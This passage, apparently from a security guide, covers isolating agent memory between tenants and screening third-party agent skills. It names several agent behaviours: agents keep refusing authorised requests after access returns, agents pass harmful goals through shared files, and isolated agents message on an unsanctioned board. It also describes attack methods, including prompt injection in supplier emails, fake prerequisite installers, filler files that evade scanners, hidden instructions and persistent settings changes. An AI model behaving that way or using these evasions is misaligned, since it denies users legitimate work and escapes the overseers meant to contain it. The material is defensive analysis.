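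Organisations can combine the methods by filtering inside the search and then checking the complete context just before the model reads it. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) uses this final check and contrasts it with benchmarks that look for leaks in the model's answers. The check also covers material from outside the search, such as a cached note, but it offers little protection against a wrong label. If Alice's appointment has no owner recorded and the system treats that as permission, both the filter and the check will let it through.

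A test of any of these designs should measure lost results as well as leaks. The test in *Securing the Agent* (2026) could serve as a template. It uses three invented tenants, each with 100 documents on overlapping topics, and runs 300 permitted queries, 300 attempts to obtain another tenant's documents, and 90 prompt injections. An attempt counts as a leak if it returns even one forbidden passage.

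### Taking identity from the session

Each of these checks compares an entry's owner with the identity that the harness attaches to the search. That identity should come from the authenticated session that began when the user logged in, never from the model. If the model supplies the tenant's name when it calls the search tool, it could supply the wrong one, either by mistake or because a supplier's email contains an instruction to do so. The search would then apply Lin and colleagues' rule correctly, but for the wrong π.

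*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) describes how MemClaw, a commercial memory service, establishes which agent is making a request. Each agent has an access key. MemClaw's gateway deletes any agent identity that the caller has put in the request and inserts the one tied to the key, so a model can't pass as another agent just by claiming to be it.

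Alice's fact lost its owner because background jobs have no login session. These jobs have to keep each item labeled with its owner from input to output, even when one batch contains entries from several users.

Knowing an entry's identifier should not be enough to reach it. *memorywire* considers an operator who is authorised for one agent and guesses the identifier of another agent's memory to approve, merge or delete it. Its software makes the change only if the identifier, the owner and the entry's current state all match. It gives the same error whichever one is wrong, so the operator cannot tell from it which guess was right. These checks stop someone from moving between agents by guessing identifiers. But everyone who uses the review screen shares one access token, so the software cannot tell operators apart or restrict each one to a single tenant. The plan for the next version includes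 a list of permitted agents for each operator.

### What a test of MemClaw found

MemClaw lets groups of agents, which it calls fleets, share memory within a tenant. Each entry's scope is one agent, a team, the whole tenant, or a restricted set defined by a policy. Each entry also records who wrote it and when, the entries it came from, and any entry it replaces. Margalit and colleagues identified four ways shared memory can fail and tested the live service for each in May 2026.

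| Failure | Example at the wholesaler | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised leakage | The sales agent reads notes meant for accounts | An agent could fetch another fleet's entry by its identifier |
| Stale propagation | One agent records a supplier's new address, but another still uses the old one | Agents in the same fleet found new entries in 117 of 120 checks |
| Contradiction persistence | Two account numbers for Marsh Timber both count as current | The newer entry replaced the older in all 90 cases where the service saved both |
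| Provenance collapse | Nobody can find the email behind an account number | The testers traced all 50 four-step chains to the right writers |

The leakage test used four fleets of six agents. One agent in each fleet wrote two notes, one for its fleet and one for itself alone, and every agent then searched for all eight notes. Agents found the note in 72 (44%) of the 164 searches where they should not have, and missed it in four of the 28 where they were permitted to see it. Yet in the test of stale propagation, agents outside the fleet found none of its notes in 80 searches. The two results are hard to reconcile, so it is unclear how well the search filter works.

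The clearest fault appeared when an agent fetched an entry by its identifier. MemClaw gives agents trust levels, and an agent at level 1 is not allowed to read another fleet's entries, but in the test it could. The gateway had identified the agent correctly, but the code that fetched the entry checked only the tenant. The operator fixed this the next day. In a retest, the service refused all 36 forbidden requests from level 1 agents and allowed all 36 requests from level 2 agents, which may read across fleets. The retest covered only fetching by identifier, so the 44% figure is still the latest measurement for searches.

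The test also showed that two safeguards can conflict. MemClaw rejects new entries that closely resemble old ones, and checks the rest for contradictions only after saving them. "Marsh Timber's account ends in 4417" and "Marsh Timber's account ends in 9026" are almost the same sentence, so MemClaw can reject a correction as a near-duplicate before checking whether it contradicts the old entry. The service rejected 206 of 400 entries in this test. Many were exact duplicates, partly because the test sentences were repetitive, so real use would probably produce fewer rejections. Margalit and colleagues suggest running the contradiction check first when an entry states a fact in structured form.

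The same group built both MemClaw and the test, which is a reason for caution, though it reported its own service's faults prominently. The test also used a single tenant, so it did not check the separation between tenants, which is the most important boundary for a business choosing a shared service. Margalit and colleagues expect the gateway to reject one tenant's requests for another's entries.

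### Moving a private note into shared memory

Promotion means moving a note from one agent's private memory into a store that other agents can read. The note must be reliable enough for those agents to act on, and they must be entitled to see it.

*MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses reliability by giving each note a risk score based on its origin, history and wording, using fixed rules instead of a language model. A score of 0.34 or higher blocks promotion, but ordinary recall allows scores up to 0.48. An agent may therefore keep using a note that is rated too risky to share.

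In a test with poisoned memories, Xiong and colleagues removed one check at a time. Removing the promotion check did the most damage. The agents completed 60.0% of tasks correctly, down from 73.6%. Among agents the attacker did not control, the share of final answers that drew on poisoned memory and failed rose from 0.9% to 14.5%. This makes sense because one bad note in a shared store can mislead every agent that reads it.

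However, MAPLE-Guard learned which notes to trust partly from whether the agents' answers matched the benchmark's correct answers. On a different set of tasks, withholding this feedback cut the success rate from 88.4% to 67.7%. A business would seldom have such prompt and reliable feedback.

These tests cover poisoning, so they don't measure disclosure. An accurate note about an employee's sick leave would be safe by MAPLE-Guard's standard, but it still should not go into a shared store. Before promoting a note, the harness has to check whether everyone who can read the destination is also allowed to read the note's sources.

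An organisation also has to decide who may promote a note. MemClaw requires a high trust level (3) to move an entry to any other agent. Margalit and colleagues think sharing within a fleet should need no more trust than writing a note for that fleet, and that the higher level should apply only to moves across fleets. The wholesaler could make a similar distinction by letting its invoice agent tell the rest of the accounts team that Marsh Timber bills in two instalments, but having a person decide whether the sales team should know.

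### When someone leaves a project

Permissions change after the agent has written its notes. Collaborative Memory, a 2025 design by Rezazadeh and colleagues, stores permissions separately and updates them over time. Lin and colleagues describe it as a graph that links principals to the resources they may use. Margalit and colleagues note that each memory has a provenance record that nobody can alter. The system filters what each user can see before it assembles the context, according to *Authorization Before Context*.

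Suppose Priya, who works for the wholesaler, joins a confidential project to replace Marsh Timber with another supplier. Her agent writes a note that combines the project plan with last year's invoices. When she leaves the project, an administrator removes her link to the plan. In such a system, the note's record still lists the plan as a source, so the next search on Priya's behalf can leave the note out without anyone having to find and relabel it.

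The same should apply to every note derived from the plan, including those in Priya's private memory. As with the confidentiality labels described earlier, a reader needs permission for all of a note's sources. Priya may still read the invoices, so her agent could write a new note from those alone. Her agent loses less if it keeps separate notes on separate subjects, because one forbidden source makes the whole of a mixed summary unavailable. Notes she wrote for the project should stay with the project because her colleagues still need them, but having written them does not entitle her to keep reading them.

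Changing the graph also doesn't remove text already in the model's context. If Priya has a session open when she leaves, the plan may still be in that context or in a compaction summary. The harness has to close the session or rebuild its context under her new permissions.

To test for these problems, Lin and colleagues propose running the same history in three versions, in which the person keeps access, loses it, or loses and then regains it. At each point, the tester records what the search returns, what reaches the model, and what the agent discloses or does. The third version is easy to overlook, but they cite work on agents that keep refusing an authorised request because they rely on an earlier refusal. If Priya rejoins the project, her agent may still have a note that she is not allowed to see the plan, and that note needs to expire when the restriction does.

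Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *GateMem* that most benchmarks assume a single user, which leaves shared assistants in hospitals, workplaces and households little studied. Their benchmark gives several people one shared history. According to Lin and colleagues, it checks each requester for permitted use as well as for access violations.

### Other places where agents can write

Agents also exchange information outside the memory store. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Al Mallah and Badu-Marfo, 2026) lists messages between agents and the arguments they pass to tools as routes for sensitive data, and warns that audits of final outputs miss them. For example, an agent that correctly withholds a price from a customer may already have sent it to another tenant's agent.

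How agents are connected also affects how much memory leaks between them. *Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured leakage across different connection patterns and recommends few connections or a hierarchy, with restrictions on agents that link many others. At the wholesaler, a coordinating agent that talks to both accounts and sales would need the tightest limits, because a leak through it could reach either team.

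Closing the official memory store may not be enough to keep agents apart. Lin and colleagues cite experiments by Das and colleagues in which researchers gave agents harmful goals and then disabled their memory, but some agents still passed the goals on through shared files. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. Separation therefore has to cover every place where one agent can write and another can read, such as shared folders, ticket comments, calendars and logs.

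### What sharing is worth

Strict separation can also keep agents from getting information they need. *Governed Memory* (Taheri, 2026) describes a company where one agent learns that a customer is comparing three suppliers, and hours later another agent sends that customer a generic sales email. A support agent solves a serious problem for the customer, and months later a renewal agent presents the same problem as a selling point. When the legal team changes a rule on data handling, nothing passes the change on to 14 agent configurations in three teams.

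Taheri's proposed architecture has four layers. The first stores free-text facts and structured values, such as deal size, from the same source material. The second selects the policies that apply to a task, and the third searches the memories. The last checks the quality of what the system extracts and adjusts the definitions it uses. A partition keeps each organisation's data apart. Within it, the search can also filter by a key from the organisation's customer records, so that a question about one customer does not bring back facts about another.

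In Taheri's tests, 500 adversarial queries produced no leaks between customers. Taheri works for Personize.ai, which sells the system, so independent confirmation would be useful. The test may also miss the most likely faults, because rewording a query should make no difference if the filter works. Alice's fact leaked because a background step lost the record of who owned it, and MemClaw's entries leaked because one piece of code skipped a check. A tester could find such faults by looking for entries with missing owners and by trying every route to an entry, not just the search.

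Sharing everything is probably unnecessary. Taheri found that the quality of the agents' output stopped improving at about seven memories per customer or company. The exact number will vary, but the finding suggests that an organisation can get much of the benefit from a small set of reviewed facts. Restrictions can also go too far. In a separate evaluation that Lin and colleagues cite, a policy that reduced leaks also made the agent share less of what it was allowed to.

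The software company's tenants are often competitors and gain little from one another's notes, so separate stores seem worthwhile. Colleagues at the wholesaler gain much more from sharing, so a team-wide store with filters and a promotion check would suit them better than a private memory for each employee.

Even between tenants, separation can block useful information. If the email about Marsh Timber's new bank account is a fraud, other merchants that buy from Marsh Timber may get the same email, and their agents cannot learn from the wholesaler's experience. If the wholesaler agrees, the software company's staff could still send customers a short notice advising them to phone Marsh Timber before changing its bank details. The notice would not mention the wholesaler, its orders or its prices.

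## Screening third-party skills

If an employee installs a skill that a stranger wrote, the agent will follow the stranger's instructions with the employee's access, even if the wholesaler keeps competitors' notes apart. For example, someone in accounts might find a free invoice-matching skill on a public marketplace. The marketplace, the wholesaler or both can screen the package for signs that it is malicious before the agent loads it.

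### What a skill package contains

A skill is a folder with a file called SKILL.md. The file begins with metadata, such as a name, a description and sometimes trigger phrases and permissions. Instructions in ordinary language follow. The folder can also contain scripts, reference documents and templates.

The agent sees only a skill's metadata until a request matches the description. It then loads the instructions and runs the scripts when the instructions call for them. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out in *MalSkillBench* that an attacker can exploit each stage. An overly broad description may make a skill load for unrelated tasks, the instructions can misdirect the agent, and the scripts can steal files.

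A skill's scripts usually run with all the permissions of the person using the agent. *SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports that harnesses typically pass SKILL.md to the model as a user message, so instructions written by a stranger can have the same authority as the employee's request.

### Harm in ordinary language

Code scanners look for dangerous commands and for code used in earlier attacks. This works on some skills. Guo and colleagues found a "calculator" skill whose script gave an attacker remote control of the computer, using code that did the same thing as code in a known malicious Python package. But another skill, which posed as a connection to Google Workspace, had a "Prerequisites" section with instructions for the agent to download and run a helper program. The section read like ordinary installation advice, and the harmful program was not included in the skill's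 files.

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) labelled 632 harmful features in 157 malicious skills. They found 84.2% in SKILL.md and only 8.5% in script files. Attacks on the agent through its instructions made up 33.1% of the total, so at least half of all the features must have been commands or similar patterns inside SKILL.md rather than plain-language instructions. A scanner that opens only script files would miss both the instructions and the commands in that document.

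Even a scanner that reads everything in a skill has to judge whether each action fits the skill's purpose. Reading the mailbox fits a skill that matches invoices but not one that converts dates. An attacker can also split an attack into parts that look harmless separately. For example, the document might tell the agent to save a settings file that a script later loads.

### Why estimates range from 0.16% to 26%

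For *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025. After removing duplicates, deleted projects, non-English skills and very short ones, they scanned 31,132 and reported at least one "vulnerability" in 26.1%. They use the word to cover deliberate theft, careless programming and patterns that could merely enable harm, such as access to more files than a task needs, because their scanner cannot reliably tell these apart. Only 5.2% of the skills had patterns that the researchers thought strongly suggested malice.

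A month later, Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces. They used pattern matching and a language model to flag 4,287 as suspicious. They ran each of these several times in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys, and 762 showed at least one warning sign. Two reviewers examined those 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection. A single actor had produced 54.1% of the malicious skills from a template that imitated well-known brands. The marketplaces removed all 157.

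That 0.16% is a minimum. The researchers also examined 413 of the 4,130 suspect skills they had not confirmed as malicious, and 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions to work. If that rate holds for all 4,130, the researchers missed about 78 attacks, and the true share is at least 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that had not gone off within the 60-second test. These could raise the share much further, but a dormant trigger does not prove malice.

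The security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, and judged 341 of them (12%) to be malicious.

| Study | Population | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 skills from two marketplaces, December 2025 | At least one risky pattern, deliberate or not | 26.1% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 skills from the same marketplaces, January 2026 | Suspicious behaviour when run, confirmed by two reviewers | 0.16% |
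| Koi | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub, early February 2026 | Malicious in Koi's judgment | 12% |

The first two studies used similar populations, but the first counted skills with risky patterns, most of which are not attacks, while the second counted malicious skills. The second and third both counted malicious skills but in different places. Koi traced 335 of its 341 malicious skills to one campaign, and without that campaign its share falls to 6 of 2,522, or 0.24%. The share also changed quickly. By 16 February, Koi's count had more than doubled to 824, but the share had fallen below 8% because the total had grown to more than 10,700 skills.

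Two counts of the same marketplace can also differ. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirms just 76 malicious skills in a historical copy of ClawHub, which Guo and colleagues put at 3,984 skills. The researchers did not have time to review everything their detectors flagged, so the 76 includes only skills they had finished reviewing. They counted all versions of a skill as one, but counted copies under new names or authors separately.

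None of these percentages is the chance that the wholesaler's next skill will be malicious, because employees don't choose skills at random and attackers most often imitate popular ones.

### ClawHub from February to June 2026

Koi named the main campaign ClawHavoc. Its skills had professional-looking documentation and offered functions such as cryptocurrency tracking or video summaries, and some were named with misspellings of "ClawHub". Nearly all used the prerequisite trick. On Windows, the instructions led to a password-protected archive, which an antivirus scanner cannot open. On a Mac, the instructions were to copy a command from a web page. The command installed a program that steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) reported the findings on 3 February.

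Later that month, ClawHub began checking every skill with VirusTotal, which compares files with a database of known malware (The Hacker News, *Malicious ClawHub Skills*, 2026). According to OpenClaw, ClawHub packs the skill into an archive, computes a content hash and looks it up in VirusTotal's records. If there is no earlier analysis, VirusTotal scans the archive and a language model reviews the whole package, starting with SKILL.md. ClawHub approves skills that the model rates benign, adds a warning to those rated suspicious and blocks those rated malicious. It rescans all active skills daily. OpenClaw cautioned that a harmful instruction in natural language would not match a virus signature. ClawHub also added its own scanner, ClawScan.

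Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the ClawHub marketplace from February to May and found five malicious skills that it had not blocked. Two posed as assistants for financial traders and installed password-stealing software using the same prerequisite trick as ClawHavoc. The automated audit had given one of these a "Pass", although the skill used the same method as more than 300 others already exposed. A third hid known malware in an oversized file. The fourth steered users towards financial products that earned its publisher a commission. The fifth got agents to pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet. The operator bought a new token at the lowest price before giving any to the agents, and could then sell it at a profit to outside buyers who mistook the agents' activity for real demand.

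OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts. The finding shows that attackers could reuse a publicised method after the new checks were in place, but not how many other such skills remained among the more than 64,000 that Guo and colleagues report on ClawHub. The oversized file is perhaps more worrying, because another security company had disclosed that skill in March and users could still download it in mid-May. Someone at the marketplace needed to act on the public report, and improving the scanner would not have changed that.

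On 1 June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help screen its skills. According to Unit 42, this involves documenting what each skill does and running NVIDIA's analysis tool on every skill.

### How malicious skills get past a scanner

The oversized file in Unit 42's study began with the malicious text, followed by 22 megabytes of filler. Many scanners skip very large files to save time, so the filler kept them from reading the malicious text. A marketplace can prevent this by refusing any file that its scanner cannot process.

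Other attackers exploit reviewers' habits. Two of the skills Koi found performed the market searches they advertised, but a command hidden among hundreds of working lines gave the attacker control during an ordinary search. Reviewers might miss such a command because they often concentrate on installation steps. A plausible function can also keep reviewers from noticing a harmful one. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) classifies 82 skills that used this kind of disguise, 34 of which were malicious installers. Another example in the paper is a stock-analysis tool that sent every data request through a server named in the skill.

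An attacker can also delay the harm until a certain date or request, so a 60-second test may not reveal it. Attackers can hide instructions from scanners in comments or invisible characters, but the agent may miss them too. Guo and colleagues generated malicious skills and checked whether an agent responded to the planted instruction, either by following it or by noticing and refusing it. The agent responded in 89.7% of cases when the whole skill was built around the instruction, but in only 62.5% when the instruction was hidden.

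### Content fetched after installation

The skill that earned commissions for its publisher, money-radar, offered comparisons of banks, brokerages, cryptocurrency exchanges and money-transfer services. Every time it ran, it first instructed the agent to download a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website. Each product had a link that credited the publisher with the sale. The skill instructed the agent always to use those links in its answers, which looked to the user like expert advice.

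The publisher could change the recommendations by editing the list on the website. The skill would stay the same, so its content hash would still match and a daily scan of its files would find nothing new. Inspection at publication can show that a skill downloads a list, but not what will be on the list next month. An attacker can also replace a prerequisite program hosted on an outside page without changing the skill. Tool descriptions fetched from a remote server, discussed earlier, cause a similar problem.

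Unit 42 recommends that organisations watch a skill's network traffic and compare every connection with its documentation. This would expose a calculator that contacts an unknown server, but it probably would not have exposed money-radar, whose SKILL.md openly named the website. Banning all downloads would stop such skills but also many useful ones, including any that need current exchange rates. A narrower rule would let a skill fetch data only from sources the organisation has approved for that purpose. For a skill that compares timber merchants, for instance, the wholesaler could supply the list of merchants itself.

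A skill can also make changes that remain after it is used or removed. Guo and colleagues describe a project set-up skill that changed Claude Code's settings so that every later session downloaded and ran the attacker's code, even if nobody used the skill again. Some ClawHavoc skills scheduled a recurring task that continued after the user removed them. Scanning the skill's folder would then be too late, because the harmful part would be somewhere else.

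### What scanners catch and what they flag by mistake

#### Fixed rules

Static screening examines a skill's files without running them. SkillsMetric is a static scanner that combines searches for dangerous terms with checks such as whether a script reads a password, encodes it and sends it out. Chen and colleagues tested it on 2,000 ordinary skills and 266 malicious ones, most of which they made by inserting attacks into real skills. The scanner caught 93% of attacks that sent data out but only 42% of prompt injections, and the injections it caught contained blocks of code. It caught none of the 11 attacks that destroyed files, because a malicious command to delete a folder looks the same as one in an ordinary clean-up script.

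Some of these groups are very small, with only 12 prompt injections, so the exact rates could be quite inaccurate. The pattern still makes sense, because static rules can detect an unusual sequence of code but not the reason someone wants a folder deleted. Chen and colleagues also scanned the SKILL.md files of 138,133 real skills. The scanner flagged 1.75%, and the highest-scoring skills were mostly legitimate security tools.

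#### Language models

A language model can compare what a skill does with its stated purpose. MalSkillBench has the broadest comparison, with 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 of the most downloaded skills on ClawHub, which Guo and colleagues treated as harmless. They generated 3,214 of the malicious skills and tested them in a sandbox, collected 703 that attackers had published, and took the rest from existing scanners' test files.

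| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Caught among the 703 real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Many malware-detection engines | 21.6% | 0.1% | 87.9% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Fixed rules | 28.7% | 2.1% | 77.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 15.5% | 74.0% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner (full) | Rules and language model | 98.4% | 23.4% | At least 92% |
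| Cisco Skill Scanner (LLM) | Rules and language model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 98.2% |

(The last figure for Sentry is a minimum, calculated from its results on the four most common kinds of attack.)

VirusTotal did badly on the benchmark as a whole but well on the real attacks, because those attacks were very similar. Two accounts had published 81% of them, and 86.6% delivered malware. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the attacks that delivered malware but only 9.1% of those that stole credentials. A marketplace that judged its scanner by recent attacks could therefore be badly prepared for a different campaign. VirusTotal's low false-alarm rate also calls for some caution, since the harmless skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which uses VirusTotal.

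In Guo and colleagues' detailed results, Sentry caught 97.6% of prompt injections, which doesn't support their summary's claim that the strongest detector collapses on these attacks. The drop is clearer for AI-Infra-Guard, which caught 99.2% of attacks in code and 74.8% of prompt injections. The two tools ran on different language models, so some of the gap between the tools may come from the models.

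Scanners that check only a skill's code or only its instructions did worse. GuardDog, which checks software packages, caught 15.4% of the malicious skills. DataSentinel, a prompt-injection detector, caught 99.7% but also flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 harmless ones. Rejecting every skill that either type of tool flags catches more attacks, but it also includes the false alarms from both.

These false alarms matter a great deal when attacks are rare. If p is the share of skills that are malicious, r the share of those that a scanner catches, and f the share of harmless skills that it flags, then

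share of flagged skills that are malicious = p × r ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f).

If 0.16% of skills are malicious (p = 0.16%), Sentry's rates from the table imply that 0.7% of its alerts, or about one in 150, are real attacks. At ClawHub's 12% in early February, the share would have been 36%. A reviewer who sees 149 harmless skills for each malicious one may start to approve them without reading.

*SkillLite* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) combines fixed rules with a small language model to reduce false alarms. The rules first collect everything in the package that could matter for security. The model reads SKILL.md and lists the abilities that the stated task should require, then uses this list and the collected evidence to decide whether the skill is malicious. On MalSkillBench, SkillLite caught 86.9% of attacks and flagged 5.1% of harmless skills, taking an average of 27.4 seconds per skill.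 On another benchmark, it caught 96.1% of attacks with the list of expected abilities and 29.2% without it.

Ou and colleagues tested scanners on 157 confirmed malicious skills from Liu, Chen and colleagues and 299 harmless ones. SkillLite caught 73.7% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless ones. AI-Infra-Guard caught 87.3% and wrongly flagged 16.7%, and took almost five times as long. SkillLite's combined score was slightly better, but an organisation that worries more about missed attacks than extra reviews might still prefer AI-Infra-Guard. NVIDIA's SkillSpector caught at most 20.9%. That is discouraging if ClawHub now uses this tool, although Ou and colleagues ran it with a small model and NVIDIA may use a better one.

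When a scanner flags a skill, a reviewer can also check whether the surrounding code repository supports the skill's stated purpose, as *Context Matters* (2026) does. For example, code that reads passwords may be reasonable in a repository for a password manager. This check should help with security tools in particular, though an attacker could put a malicious skill inside a copy of a genuine project.

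#### Running the skill

Runtime screening can provide direct evidence, such as a fake key arriving at an outside address. In tests by Liu, Chen and colleagues, static checks, trial runs and human review together produced almost no false alarms. Trial runs alone produced many more. Of the 762 skills that raised a warning sign, 605 were not confirmed, and most of those were harmless tools with security functions. Prompt injection is harder to confirm through trial runs, because an agent that gives biased advice may leave no unusual file or connection. Guo and colleagues had to rely mainly on another language model to judge such cases.

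#### Which skills get the slower checks

Chen and colleagues suggest starting with a static scan, which can process more than 100 skills a second, and sending only the roughly 2% with suspicious scores to a language model. They estimate that this would cost about a fiftieth as much as having a language model review every skill. But their scanner scored the file-destroying attacks below its threshold, so similar attacks could pass the scan and never reach the language model, which might have caught them.

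A large marketplace may have to accept some of this risk. Screening 64,000 skills at 27.4 seconds each would take one machine about 20 days, and repeating that daily would need at least 20 machines. The wholesaler needs to examine only the few skills it wants. It can run a language-model scanner on each one, then have a person read the whole package and ask why matching invoices requires each file, command and outside connection. If a skill lists another program as a prerequisite, the wholesaler should screen that program too or choose a different skill, because fake prerequisites delivered 607 of the 703 real attacks in MalSkillBench.

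## Approving skills and limiting what they can do

A skill can be free of malicious code and still have access to far more than its job requires. Suppose someone in the wholesaler's accounts team asks for a skill that writes a monthly report on suppliers. The skill only needs to read the files in one folder and save a draft. But the agent that loads it can also read and send email, and run commands on the computer through a shell. The skill's instructions can direct the agent to do any of this.

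*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this mismatch the "consent gap". The employee approves a description, perhaps after reading the instructions, and the skill can then do everything the agent can do. The approval applies to all later sessions. It also still applies after the skill changes, because it is tied to the skill's identity and not to a particular version of its files.

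### From request to retirement

An organisation can narrow the gap with an approval process that covers the whole life of a skill:

| Step | What it establishes | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Private catalogue | Employees install from a source the organisation controls, and each skill has an owner | That the skills in it are safe |
| Review of instructions and scripts | A named person thinks the contents fit the purpose | How a model will interpret the instructions for every request |
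| Test runs | The skill worked on the cases tried | What it does on a date or request nobody tried |
| Declared permissions | What the author says the skill needs | That anything stops it from using more |
| Signature | The holder of a key endorsed these exact files | That the files do what their description claims |
| Approved version | Everyone runs the files that passed review | That outside pages and programs the skill uses stay the same |
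| Limited rollout | How the skill performs on a few employees' real work | That it will suit other teams |
| Withdrawal | The catalogue no longer supplies the skill | That every copy and every effect is gone |

The catalogue only helps if the harness refuses skills from anywhere else. In an attack known as dependency confusion, an attacker publishes a skill under the same name as an internal one, hoping that the harness will fetch the public version instead.

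Reviewers need to read the metadata as carefully as the instructions. Because the metadata loads in every session, an instruction hidden there can take effect even if nobody uses the skill. Reviewers also need to read the scripts because, as Li and colleagues point out, the model sees only a script's output, never its code.

A script's behavior can change after review even if nobody edits the script. If it names a helper package but no version, the computer may install whatever version is current when the script runs, and an attacker can publish a malicious one after the review. The reviewer should insist on exact versions. The reviewer should also check that each package exists, because language models sometimes invent package names when they write scripts, and attackers register those names.

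For the test runs, the wholesaler could copy last month's files, connect a dummy mailbox, and compare the result with the report an employee wrote by hand. The comparison matters because, as *Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) observes, a log showing that an agent opened a skill's instructions does not show that it carried them out. Two employees might then use the skill alongside the old method for a month or two before everyone gets it.

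Withdrawing a skill is difficult because the skill format has no way to pass the withdrawal on to installed copies. Li and colleagues cite a July 2026 campaign in which hosting platforms removed the malicious skills within twelve hours of notification, but copies remained in other repositories and on users' machines. Within one organisation, a harness that checks the catalogue every time it loads a skill would solve this problem.

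The owner also needs to know which work a faulty skill affected. A list of installed skills isn't enough, because it doesn't show which skill and version were used in a particular run. Xia and colleagues compared eight agent systems with their reference design and rated 15 responsibilities as only partly met or not established. Of these, 14 concerned evidence and feedback. Removing the report skill may therefore be easier than finding the reports that contain its errors.

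### Why a declaration is not a limit

The skill format has an optional field, `allowed-tools`, in which an author lists tools. Xia and colleagues describe it as experimental pre-approval. In an example from the Claude Code documentation, the field lists three commands for saving changes to a project. If the host's policy honours the field, the agent may run those commands without asking, but only during the turn in which someone invoked the skill. The skill's instructions can stay in context after that. Leaving a tool off the list doesn't by itself stop the agent from using it, though a reviewer might mistake the list for a limit.

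The field's effect also depends on the software. Li and colleagues report that Claude Code uses it when authorising tools, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, does not read it. If the wholesaler reviewed a skill in Claude Code and deployed it with the SDK, the reviewer would have relied on a line that the SDK does not enforce.

For the report skill, suppose an attacker has hidden an instruction in a supplier's file in the reports folder. It directs the agent to find the payroll files and email them to an outside address. If the model follows the instruction, the outcome depends on what the software around it permits:

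| What limits the skill | Can the agent read the payroll files? | Can it email anything out? |
|---|---|---|
| SKILL.md tells it to read only the reports folder | Yes | Yes |
| The file tool opens only that folder, but the shell and mailbox remain | Yes, through the shell | Yes |
| The file tool opens only that folder, and the shell is off | No | Yes, including the supplier files and old emails |
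| It has the folder and a place for drafts, with no shell, mailbox or network | No | No |

The mistake in the second row is easy to make. Xia and colleagues turned their design into checks for two agent frameworks, Deep Agents and Hermes, and found a way to bypass the rules on file tools through the shell. The restriction also has to cover the skill's own scripts, which can open files without calling the agent's file tool.

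To achieve the setup in the last row, the wholesaler could run the skill in a separate helper agent, inside a container that holds only the reports folder and a drafts folder. The main agent would keep its mailbox access and send the report once an employee has approved it. The format has another optional field that asks for a separate context, but the specification doesn't require a harness to follow it, so the wholesaler would have to configure the separation itself. Claude Code also offers file and network isolation, which is off by default. Even with this setup, the attacker might get the model to put false figures in the draft. Because the skill is allowed to write the draft, only a reader who checks the figures would notice.

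### Verification levels in Metere's schema

If an organisation can't rely on a skill's description of itself, it can ask a person to approve every risky action. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) argues that people will soon approve everything without reading it. The paper instead proposes examining each skill once, recording how thorough the examination was, and asking for approval of fewer actions when it was more thorough.

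Each skill carries a signed manifest that lists the signer, version, classification, permitted capabilities and verification level. Capabilities can be narrow, so the report skill's manifest could permit reading from one path and writing to another instead of file access in general. The schema divides actions into reversible ones, which the harness can undo by itself from a recent copy, and irreversible ones, such as sending an email or making a payment.

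| Level | What supports it | Irreversible action on the declared list | Irreversible action not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing | A person decides | A person decides |
| Declared | An authorised signer has read the skill and vouches for the list | Goes ahead and enters the log | Goes to the approver |
| Tested | The signer's word and a test with hostile agents | As above, with the log checked against what changed | Goes to the approver |
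| Formal | A proof that software can check | Same as "tested" | Same as "tested" |

Metere describes the formal level as aspirational. The approver can be a person, a written policy or a remote service. In another passage, the harness refuses any capability that is not on the list, which conflicts with the last column. Refusal seems better for the report skill, because the skill doesn't need to send email.

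At the "declared" level, once a signer has vouched for the list, the harness runs the irreversible actions on it without human approval, so one reviewer's misreading of a script could let payments through. The wholesaler might reasonably keep human approval for payments at every level.

The harness checks signatures and levels at start-up, before it reads any outside material. A signer who may vouch only for "declared" skills cannot mark one as "tested". After start-up, nothing about a loaded skill can change until the session ends. If the agent tries to edit one, the harness treats the attempt as an irreversible action, asks for approval, and logs content hashes from before and after. An approved edit produces a new skill that must be verified before the next session. Otherwise an agent could load a verified skill, rewrite it, and keep the old level for the new text.

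To reach "tested", a skill has to pass a comparison between the log and the world. Let D be the collection of changes observed in a set of test files, each recorded as an operation and a target, and S the collection of operations the log records as approved and successfully carried out. The skill passes if

D = S.

If the log records one saved draft but two files have changed, something bypassed the gate. If the log records a deletion but the file is still there, the log is wrong. But a draft with false figures passes the check if it is saved in the right file, and so does a skill that reads the payroll and leaks it through a channel outside the files and the log. A pass shows that the log matches the changes to the files, but not that anyone wanted the logged actions.

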